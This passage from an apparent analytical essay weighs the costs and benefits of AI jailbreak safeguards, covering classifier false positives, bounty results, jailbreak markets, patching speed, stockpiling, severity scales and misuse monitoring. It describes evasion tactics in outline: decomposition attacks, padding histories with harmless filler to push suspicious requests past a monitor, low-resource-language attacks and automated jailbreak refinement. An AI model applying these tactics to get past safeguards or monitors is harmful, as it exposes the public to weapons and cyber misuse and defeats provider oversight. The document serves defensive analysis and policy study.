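The saving in computation is very large, but the improvement for honest users is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. On a consistent measure, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The company's reported 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The 0.38 is the 2025 rise in refusals over an unguarded model, and the 0.05% is the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that the new system flagged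 during a month of running in the background. That share includes any requests that really were harmful, so the false-positive rate is somewhat lower.

A serious vulnerability in the table is an attack that answers at least six of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. If the system were no more robust than the previous generation, that many queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the plain cascade's rate, they would have turned up 1.7 on average, so the test can't distinguish the final system from the cascade. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds of testing.

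Four of the attacks on the previous generation got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. No bounty participant found one for either cascade. The five less successful attacks on the plain cascade took 33 hours on average to find, and the one on the final system took 30.

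These times exclude the testers who failed. All testers together spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. At $200 an hour, that comes to about $347,000, compared with $6,000 for the successful attack, which was only a partial jailbreak. An attacker who can't know in advance whether they will succeed should expect the search to cost closer to $347,000.

Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the plain cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty's failure to find any for that system therefore depended as much on who took part as on the strength of the defence.

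### Staff and testers

In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic moved employees from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It has since been setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Anthropic has not published what its safeguards staff cost.

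Outside testers are cheap by comparison. The 2025 bounty paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks (the middle of a range that starts at about 3,000), or about $20 an hour. A contest can buy skilled work at this price because most entrants win little or nothing. The true hourly cost may be higher, since the estimate relies partly on self-reported hours and the payments exclude the cost of the employees who ran the programme and graded the results.

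Some of the staff's work has little to do with AI. During the same bounty, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Investigators traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. A provider has to keep testing the ordinary software around a classifier for as long as it runs the service, or attackers can use such errors to get around the classifier with little effort.

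### Small costs at large volume

An attacker develops a jailbreak once, while the provider pays to run classifiers on every request, nearly all of which are harmless. In a hypothetical example with invented values, a provider handles 1 billion requests a day.

| Cost | Assumption | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | $0.0001 per request | $36.5 million |
| Harmless work blocked | 0.05% of requests, at $1 of lost time each | $182.5 million |
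| Staff | 100 people at $400,000 each | $40 million |
| **Total** | | **$259 million** |

The cost per request is less than a tenth of a cent. Users bear most of it, even though the classifiers block only one request in 2,000. A provider that counted only its own spending, $76.5 million, would leave out the larger share that falls on users.

If these safeguards raise the cost of a jailbreak from $100 to $10,000, the attacker pays an extra $9,900, about 14 million times the $0.0007 that the defence costs per request. That ratio overstates the defender's advantage because it compares an attacker's whole project with a single request. Attackers would have to buy about 26,000 jailbreaks a year before their extra spending matched the total cost of the defence.

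Even a match would not make the defence worthwhile, because money that an attacker wastes is no benefit to anyone else. Someone who pays $10,000 for a jailbreak and goes ahead does as much damage as someone who paid $100. Higher costs help only when they lead attackers to give up, do less or get caught. The test is therefore

**harm avoided > computation + staff + harmless work blocked + lost availability**

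If the imaginary safeguards prevent 1,000 frauds a year that would have cost victims $50,000 each, they avoid $50 million of harm and aren't worth $259 million. If they instead lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point, they avoid $1 billion of harm on average and are well worth that cost, even though the cost ratio is still 14 million to one.

This is one reason providers accept more false positives for biological weapons than for spam. It also makes their decision hard for outsiders to check, because whether it is right depends on the probability of a rare disaster, which nobody can estimate well.

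Comparisons of defences often leave out most of the burden on the provider and honest users. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences on six small open-weight models and measured refusals of safe requests, accuracy and computation as well as protection. The most protective method, in which the model first examines the request, cut the share of unsafe prompts that one model accepted from 28% to 1%. On another model, the same method refused more than half of a set of safe prompts that contained sensitive words. The defence that needed the most computation, which processes several altered versions of a prompt, lowered the first model's 28% only to 27.5%. These were simple defences on weak models, so the numbers won't carry over to a leading hosted system, but a table of blocked attacks alone would have left out both the refusals of safe prompts and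 the computation used.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, wherever they were. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone the same day.

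Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Most of what is public about the jailbreak comes from the company, which had an obvious interest in playing it down, but others can check its main argument. It says that several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no uplift.

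The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique, not to jailbreaks in general. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier prevented very little harm, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. It also inconvenienced programmers. But it was probably still worth having if it helped persuade the government to lift the controls, since the suspension had deprived every customer of Fable 5 for about 18 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers lost only Fable 5's advantage over the next best model.

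The episode also shows that a safeguard failure can do serious damage even when no attacker benefits. The provider and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### The safety margin

Before the withdrawal, users were already complaining that Fable 5 blocked too much. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifier to block some harmless requests that were close to being harmful, so that a small mistake would not let a harmful one through. It calls this band of blocked harmless requests a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

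A wide margin makes jailbreaks less useful. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only slightly, so the attacker gets an answer to a request that was probably harmless. Anthropic places the Amazon technique in this category. To get answers to dangerous requests, an attacker needs a jailbreak that shifts the boundary further, which should be harder to find. The margin also blocks honest users' requests when their work falls inside it.

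At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption rather than a false-positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues report, because one session can contain many requests. If a session has 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering the safeguards, 5% of sessions works out to about 0.26% of requests, which is still about five times the rate Cunningham and colleagues report.

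The safeguards also affect some users far more than the average suggests. *Claude Fable 5*, a blog post by the security firm CovertSwarm, observes that an ordinary office worker would barely notice the 5%, but that it covers the whole job of someone in security. SC Media reported that IBM's Valentina Palmiotti complained that the model refused even to read a blog post if it had some connection to hacking, and that another security veteran, Matt Suiche, found that asking for "secure code" triggered the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when independent testers ran one programming benchmark, Fable 5 handed 100% of the work to the weaker Opus 4.8. Customers deciding whether to pay for the new model therefore had less independent evidence.

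The notice that users get when a weaker model takes over didn't at first cover the safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier language models, so a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model or a safeguard was responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made these safeguards visible, but warned that false positives might increase as it refined the classifiers. Customers of the most capable models, including businesses, also give up some privacy, since Anthropic now keeps all their traffic for 30 days to look for misuse.

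Anthropic could have avoided the wide margin by launching Fable 5 later. It estimates that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed the launch by weeks or months for everyone, including the many customers who never ask about biology. In August 2026, two months after the launch, it retrained the biology classifier with a more detailed list of permitted uses. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Patients asking about lab results benefited most, but virologists and drug developers were still blocked.

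### Do strict safeguards hurt defenders more than attackers?

False positives are an especially difficult problem in security work because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. On its own, the request "find the vulnerabilities in this code" gives a classifier little evidence of whether a defender or an attacker sent it.

Critics can argue that a strict classifier burdens defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. Defenders make requests openly and constantly and have to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one and can spend a week looking for a jailbreak. A company's security team would have neither the time nor the permission to do that. If 1,000 defenders and 5 attackers send the same request, blocking it stops 200 defenders for every attacker, and any attacker who later finds a jailbreak has a tool that the defenders lack. The Amazon episode fits this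 argument because Anthropic itself describes what the jailbreak unlocked as routine defensive work.

Anthropic replies in part that defenders don't have to use the restricted model. It gave Mythos 5 first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and later opened a programme for others to apply. Enterprise customers outside that programme can have Mythos scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its rate of finding vulnerabilities compared with the previous version. An attacker without access to Mythos would have to break Fable's safeguards to get the same help.

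This answers the complaint for organisations that have access, though at first very few did. It does less for a small firm or volunteer programmer who hasn't applied or doesn't qualify, and the Mozilla result suggests how much they are missing. Checking who the applicants are also takes work. The reply is strongest for tasks where the restricted model is far better than anything else available, because the block then denies attackers something they can't easily replace. For tasks that older models do equally well, the block mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules.

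Anthropic has moved partway toward the critics' position. Since Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, it has let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although the safety margin stayed wide and the safeguards still triggered more readily than those on Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in early use, with reductions of 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

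The company says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection, and better classifiers have reduced the burden on honest users without making attacks easier. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, have gained the least because Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and writing exploits. They need Mythos or another company's model.

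## How sharing, patching and stockpiling change a jailbreak's cost

The decision rule divides the search cost, S, by n, the number of uses that share it. A jailbreak is usually just text, so whoever finds one can easily copy it, and n can include uses by thousands of people who did no searching.

Suppose a skilled finder spends $15,000 on a universal jailbreak, slightly more than FAR.AI's $14,200 lower bound for the two models it couldn't break. The imaginary criminal from the decision rule makes $750 per use before search costs and could make $400 another way, so search can cost at most $350 per use. A criminal who pays the full $15,000 alone must use the jailbreak at least 43 times to justify it. If 5,000 people split the cost, each pays $3, and if each uses the jailbreak 20 times, the search costs 15 cents per use.

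Users don't necessarily share the cost of a jailbreak evenly. A finder who posts it for free bears the whole cost. One who charges $10 breaks even after 1,500 sales, but the price will soon fall if buyers repost the text.

Using a copied jailbreak can still take work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the four people who got past the chemical weapons classifiers in the public demonstration needed 50 hours on average. Even after getting answers to seven of the eight questions, each of them spent at least three more hours on the last one. At $200 an hour, three hours costs $600, which is enough to make the imaginary criminal choose the alternative even if the jailbreak itself is free. A novice's time is cheaper, but a novice may need far more of it. Sharing removes S for everyone except the finder, but every user still bears U, the cost of each use.

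### Where jailbreaks change hands

In 2023 people did much of their jailbreak sharing in public. A website called JailbreakChat listed universal jailbreaks with a blank space for the user's request, and visitors voted on which ones worked. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used archived copies of the site to reconstruct how popular jailbreaks rose and fell.

The site is no longer maintained, and the trade now runs across several platforms. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes a study by Open Measures, a company that tracks threats on fringe platforms. People find jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. Posts on X advertise them and often link to the Discord groups, though Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the study, calls this last point a subjective reading.

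Most of the customers seem to have little skill. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, quotes a member recommending a jailbreak that works "for most prompts". The researchers found no notable discussion of complex adversarial prompting, as they expected given the low technical skill on these forums. This could be because a few finders supply many users, or because skilled people talk elsewhere, so the study doesn't show how many finders there are.

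Sellers also offer models that need no jailbreak. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 listings involving uncensored models on three underground forums. Of these, 20 promoted applications built on such models, and in the rest, skilled users shared instructions for building one. The researchers searched for the names of uncensored models, so their count doesn't show whether these products outsell jailbreaks.

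Attackers can share jailbreaks privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. An organisation like that can spread the effort of finding a jailbreak over many uses without posting it where a provider might see it.

### Publicity and the number of uses

Providers can read the forums where attackers share jailbreaks. Anthropic pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also checks past conversations with classifiers that are too slow or expensive to run on live ones. Each use of a jailbreak therefore gives the provider another chance to notice it, and a widely shared jailbreak is used many times.

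A rough formula shows how detection and patching limit n:

**n ≈ 1/a + r × L**

Here a is the chance that the provider discovers the jailbreak from any one use, r is the number of uses per day, and L is the number of days between discovery and a working patch. Attackers get about 1/a uses before discovery, then keep using the jailbreak until the patch arrives. The table applies this to the $15,000 jailbreak, using invented values.

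| Defence | Secret group, 10 uses a day | Public jailbreak, 10,000 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of discovery per use, patch in 5 days | 1,050 uses at $14.29 each | 51,000 uses at $0.29 each |
| The same chance, patch in 1 day | 1,010 uses at $14.85 each | 11,000 uses at $1.36 each |
| 1% chance of discovery per use, patch in 5 days | 150 uses at $100 each | 50,100 uses at $0.30 each |

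Faster patching matters a great deal for the public jailbreak but hardly at all for the secret group, which makes most of its uses before the provider knows about the jailbreak. Better detection matters mainly for the secret group. None of these search costs would stop the imaginary criminal, who can afford $350 per use, but faster patching prevents 40,000 uses of the public jailbreak.

Anthropic considers publicly available universal jailbreaks the most important threat in its weapons-related planning, which suggests that providers should put much of their effort into patching quickly. But the formula assumes that the provider patches the jailbreaks it discovers.

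### Paying people to report

A provider can also hear about a jailbreak from the person who found it. In 2025 Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction. It calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour from the top reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) raises the maximum to $35,000, or $700 an hour on the same assumption, and gives participants free access to a model with the live classifiers. These rates apply only to winners, and rewards in the earlier contest averaged about $20 an hour across all participants.

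The program covers only biology, the jailbreak has to be new, and Anthropic alone decides how much it is worth. Someone who has a jailbreak for hacking, or who doubts that the company will pay, may do better selling it on Telegram.

Barton-Cooper, a research manager who has found universal jailbreaks himself, and Gleave think companies' rules discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's covers jailbreaks it has already fixed. Someone who finds a technique that works on four companies' models and reports it to one may not be free to tell the other three, so a patch at one company leaves n almost unchanged at the others. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about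 a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies have a legal reason not to acknowledge such reports, since a written record of a known risk could help someone suing them.

Their complaint that researchers outside the bounties have no safe way to report weapons-related jailbreaks is too broad, at least for biology. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form where anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats. Since the Fable 5 episode, the company has also run an unpaid channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with hacking. It doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement and lets finders tell other affected companies.

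Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, notify every affected company at once, give them a limited time to make repairs, and then let the finder publish. Software security has had such a body since 1988. In the formula, L would then start on the same day at every company.

### How fast patches arrive and what they cover

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of patching classifiers quickly instead of trying to make them unbreakable. The researchers took one successful example of each of six jailbreaking strategies, had a language model write about 1,000 imitations per strategy, and retrained a classifier on the results. Further attacks of the same kinds then succeeded 99.6% less often, and altered versions 93.6% less often. The average success rate after retraining was 1.3% with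 the imitations and 12% without them. But the researchers had designed the altered versions in advance, whereas real attackers would have changed their methods in response to the patch.

Companies now do this on live products. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Sangfor, a Chinese security company whose classifier screens traffic for customers such as banks. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. AI agents then spend five hours writing about 4,000 training examples and three hours checking them, and retraining takes six more. Half of the training examples are harmless requests, many in the same disguise as the attack, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everyone who writes in an unusual style. The whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 when the classifier needs an extra round of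 training. The company's older manual method took 40 to 90 hours.

Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, and the models that write the examples also handle that language badly. An attacker who knew this would have good reason to look for a longer-lasting jailbreak in such languages.

Ming and colleagues also measured how widely a patch protects, using a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. After Sangfor retrained its classifier on harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, the score on such requests in customers' traffic rose from 73 to 97. It also rose from 75 to 94 on a separate set that the researchers reproduced from a published attack and kept out of the training data, so the patch covered variants of the technique. The patch did not help against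 harmful requests disguised in mathematical notation, where the score stayed between 57 and 58. Patches for four other threats raised that score only to 69, and a patch for mathematical notation then raised it to 97.

Sangfor's times leave out any period when attackers were using the jailbreak unnoticed, because timing starts only when staff have examples to work from. They also leave out the release review that new versions must pass. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, but Cisco found in its tests that many leading models are much weaker in long conversations.

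A jailbreak detector misses more attacks over time if its provider doesn't update it. Piet and colleagues trained one on jailbreaks from early 2023 and found that the share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it weekly on its own classifications, with no new human labels, cut the share missed from 4% to 0.3% at a stricter setting that wrongly flagged only one harmless request in 1,000. This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled older ones. If the detector mistakes an entirely new technique for harmless text, it will be retrained on that wrong label.

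For those cases, Piet and colleagues built a second tool that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attaches the jailbreak to known harmful requests, and checks whether a model complies. This tool raises more false alarms than the detector and misses more ordinary jailbreaks, but it caught machine-generated attacks that were new to the detector. All the data come from 2023, and nobody in the study was trying to evade the detector.

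For a leading general-purpose model, Anthropic's 2025 plan allows 1 to 10 days for most classifier adjustments and weeks to months for attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness. The response depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, the quality of the answers it elicits, what the repair would cost and how much it would burden honest users. These are planning figures, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that outsiders can't see how quickly companies really respond.

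A narrow patch can leave attackers with most of what they need. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built an automated system that started from a weak jailbreak and improved it step by step until it was universal. An attacker could do the same with whatever still partly works after a patch, which would make S lower for the next jailbreak than for the last.

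Disclosing a jailbreak makes it stop working sooner only at companies that then patch it. In May 2026 The Indian Express reported that the security firm LayerX had told Anthropic about a simple way to get Claude to attack a computer network, and that it still worked weeks later. A patch might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) attributes the failures of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to publicly documented techniques that other developers already defend against.

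Even a fast patch comes too late if one answer does the damage, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic expects that a novice trying to build a biological or chemical weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a patch within 10 days would interrupt the project. But it is unsure, because the novice might get a complete plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help. If so, S matters far more than n, and a provider would do better to spend its money making the first success harder.

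### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

Because use can lead to a patch, a finder may prefer to keep a jailbreak secret and unused. The Indian Express reports that some do hoard them. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* contains a simple model of how long a rational attacker should wait. Waiting lets the attacker use the jailbreak on a more capable model, but in the meantime the provider may fix it or somebody else may report it. The expected value of waiting d months, relative to using the jailbreak today, is

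**U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)**

(This U is not the cost of each use in the decision rule.) The half-life, h, is the number of months after which the jailbreak has a 50% chance of still working, and 2^(−d/h) is the chance that it still works after the wait. The doubling time, t, is how long AI capabilities take to double. In the model, each doubling adds the same amount of value, so a jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two, if it still worked.

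To find the best delay, take the slope of U(d), which is

**2^(−d/h) × [1/t − (ln 2/h) × (1 + d/t)]**

The slope is zero when 1 + d/t = h/(t × ln 2). Multiplying by t and rearranging gives

**d\* = max(0, h/ln 2 − t)**

The maximum keeps the waiting time from being negative. Waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is more than ln 2 (about 0.693) times the doubling time.

For t, the essay uses an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. That estimate was 4.3 months, which puts the threshold at a half-life of about 3.0 months. METR's figure from November 2026 is 3.6 months, which lowers the threshold to 2.5. Faster progress makes it worthwhile to save even fairly short-lived jailbreaks. With the newer figure, the model gives these results:

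| Half-life (months) | Best delay (months) | Chance that it still works | Expected value, compared with using it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 85% | 1.02 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 56% | 1.34 |
| 12 | 13.7 | 45% | 2.18 |
| 60 | 83.0 | 38% | 9.22 |

Just above the threshold, the gain from waiting is so small that any need for money this month would outweigh it. The gain becomes substantial only for jailbreaks that last half a year or more.

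The last row uses the half-life of a software exploit. The essay cites an estimate by Ablon and Bogart that a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the vendor, survives for a median of about five years before someone discovers and discloses it. If jailbreaks lasted that long, the best plan would be to wait almost seven years while capabilities doubled 23 times, but no attacker could sensibly plan around such a forecast.

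Jailbreaks for hosted models probably don't last nearly as long as zero-days. An attacker can use a zero-day on a victim's computer without the vendor seeing anything, and an owner who doesn't install the patch stays vulnerable. A hosted model's provider sees every request and can patch the model for all its customers at once. New models also arrive every few months, often with retrained safeguards. Grok 4.5, for example, was much harder to jailbreak for biology than Grok 4.3. Nobody has published a measured half-life for these jailbreaks, and it must vary widely between providers. If a provider leaves public techniques unpatched, the half-life could easily exceed 2.5 months.

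The assumption about value is just as uncertain. METR's estimate measures the length of the tasks models can complete, mostly in software, rather than criminal profits. If value doubled along with capabilities, an attacker should wait indefinitely when the jailbreak's half-life exceeded 3.6 months, and otherwise use it immediately. If today's models already write scam messages as well as anyone needs, waiting adds nothing. The calculation also omits the decision rule's W. If freely available models improve at the same pace as the model a saved jailbreak unlocks, the jailbreak may gain little over the alternatives.

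Not every attacker has a reason to plan this far ahead. The forum members in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* want something that works now. Stockpiling makes more sense for a state-backed group with a budget and a long list of targets. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are already doing it, but offers no direct evidence, since a successful stockpile wouldn't leave any.

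If such groups exist, tests of new models overestimate what an attack will cost. Testers who spend thousands of dollars without finding a jailbreak have measured S for an attacker who starts searching on release day. If a group found a jailbreak a year earlier and it still works, the group spends nothing more on search.

Stockpiling also raises the bounty a provider has to offer. Suppose a jailbreak with a half-life of six months is worth $30,000 to its finder if used today. A $35,000 bounty is more than that, but waiting for the best time to use the jailbreak raises its expected value to about $40,200, so the finder keeps it. The provider can raise the bounty, or it can shorten the half-life by running its own automated searches and fixing the jailbreaks they find, including ones nobody has ever used.

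### Deciding what to patch first

A provider that receives more reports than its staff can handle needs a way to rank them. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic drafted a severity scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from 0 to 4 and applies only to hacking. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores, which correspond closely to terms in the decision rule.

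| Score | What it measures | Nearest term in the decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | V compared with W |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | n |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | U |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | S |

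If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise the four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if a fix is unlikely soon.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a similar framework for comparing jailbreaks across companies. Kumari's *Explained* says the framework is meant to rank successful hacking jailbreaks so that developers can decide which to fix first. It also uses four scores, each from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, capability gain and scope make up a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. Severity and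 likelihood combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can move that rating. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on this first version.

Both systems make publicity a reason to patch sooner. Take a jailbreak that unlocks nearly everything an unguarded model could do (3 points) but has a narrow scope (1), needs skilled handling (1) and is known only to a trusted tester (0). It scores 5 in the Forum's system. If someone posts it online, the discovery score rises to 3 and the total to 8, although the jailbreak itself hasn't changed. The provider should then move it up the queue, because thousands of people can now use it without having to find it themselves.

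Older scales put more weight on reach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty for AI models, scores jailbreaks out of 10. The share of vendors affected counts for 25% of the score, the share of models for 15%, reuse across topics for 30% and the quality of the answers for 30%. In its example, a technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 topics, with 80% quality, scores 6.95. The formula measures how many people could use a jailbreak, but not whether the answers give them anything new. A technique that got every model to recite a textbook would score highly on 0DIN's scale but 0 on Anthropic's.

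The gain is measured against existing tools, including other companies' models. If one provider leaves a weakness open, the same jailbreak therefore scores lower for every other provider, which gives them a reason to make fixing it a lower priority. None of the four scores includes the burden a repair would place on honest users, so a company has to weigh that separately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome Anthropic's scale but want independent experts to be able to challenge the scores, since a company that rates its own jailbreaks has an incentive to call them minor.

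## Detecting misuse spread over many requests and accounts

A provider can catch people who use jailbreaks it has never heard of, because misuse often leaves a pattern across many requests. A classifier that judges each request separately misses two such patterns.

A run of failed attempts is one sign of misuse. With the invented values used earlier for FAR.AI's method, an attacker sends about 640 requests to find one universal jailbreak, and most of them fail. Automated searches can trigger even more flags. If the provider blocks each bad request but keeps no record of it, the attacker loses only the fee. Counting the failures exposes the attacker, because few honest users run into a safeguard hundreds of times.

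The other pattern is a harmful project divided into harmless-looking parts, which researchers call a decomposition attack. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, among other things, rather than how to build a bomb. Someone who divides a task this way needs no jailbreak and so avoids the search cost, S, but has to make more requests and put the answers together.

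### How much a divided task helps

The benchmark, which first appeared in June 2025, measures this help. The imagined attacker has a weak model without safeguards and an account with a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model divides the task, the strong model answers the parts, and the weak model assembles the result. The strong model's contribution is

**misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone**

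Older test questions couldn't measure this, because weak models could already answer them or strong models didn't refuse them. The researchers generated thousands of new questions and kept those that safety-trained models refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and that several less restricted strong models answered identically. About 1% met all three criteria, including 50 on biology. The table shows the share of these that the attacker answered correctly.

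| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Divided task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Dividing the task made the most difference against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. It refused nearly all the original questions but answered 48% of the parts. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing gets some right, and the weak model scored about as well as guessing. The uplift was smaller for a set of hacking questions. These are old models, but the result suggests that better refusals can push attackers toward dividing their tasks.

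Divided tasks are also harder to detect than jailbreaks. The researchers scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. An off-the-shelf classifier that read one prompt at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on parts of divided tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

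### Monitoring a whole history

To detect misuse spread over many requests, a monitor needs to keep a record of earlier ones. The simplest kind of record holds an account's latest requests, but an attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the suspicious ones out.

Brown and colleagues instead score every request as it arrives and keep up to 30 of the most suspicious, however old they are. With each new request, a language model reads all the saved ones and judges whether the account is harmful. If so, the provider refuses the account's later requests. In simulated histories of 10 to 400 requests, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small one. Harmless filler still caused many more false positives with every judge tested.

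On a live service, a flag usually leads to an investigation before a ban. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that reviews what the actor was doing, identifies who is responsible where the evidence allows, and then bans the accounts involved. Redwood Research suggests milder steps in the meantime, such as pausing an account with many requests awaiting review or sending moderately suspicious requests to a model too weak to help much.

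Timing also matters, because banning an account can't undo a crime that is already complete. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives credit only when a monitor's first flag falls between an AI agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. In one example, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and delivers the stolen passwords at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that nobody yet has reason to suspect, and one at message 71 would be too late. On divided tasks, the better monitors distinguished harmful histories from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95, but all 17 configurations were poor at flagging at the right moment.

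### The base-rate problem

Even an excellent detector mostly flags honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million accounts are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones would flag 95 malicious accounts and about 10,000 honest ones.

| Detector | Malicious accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Honest accounts per malicious one |
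|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 105 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 10.5 |
| The first detector, then an independent check that catches 95% and wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 100 | 1.1 |

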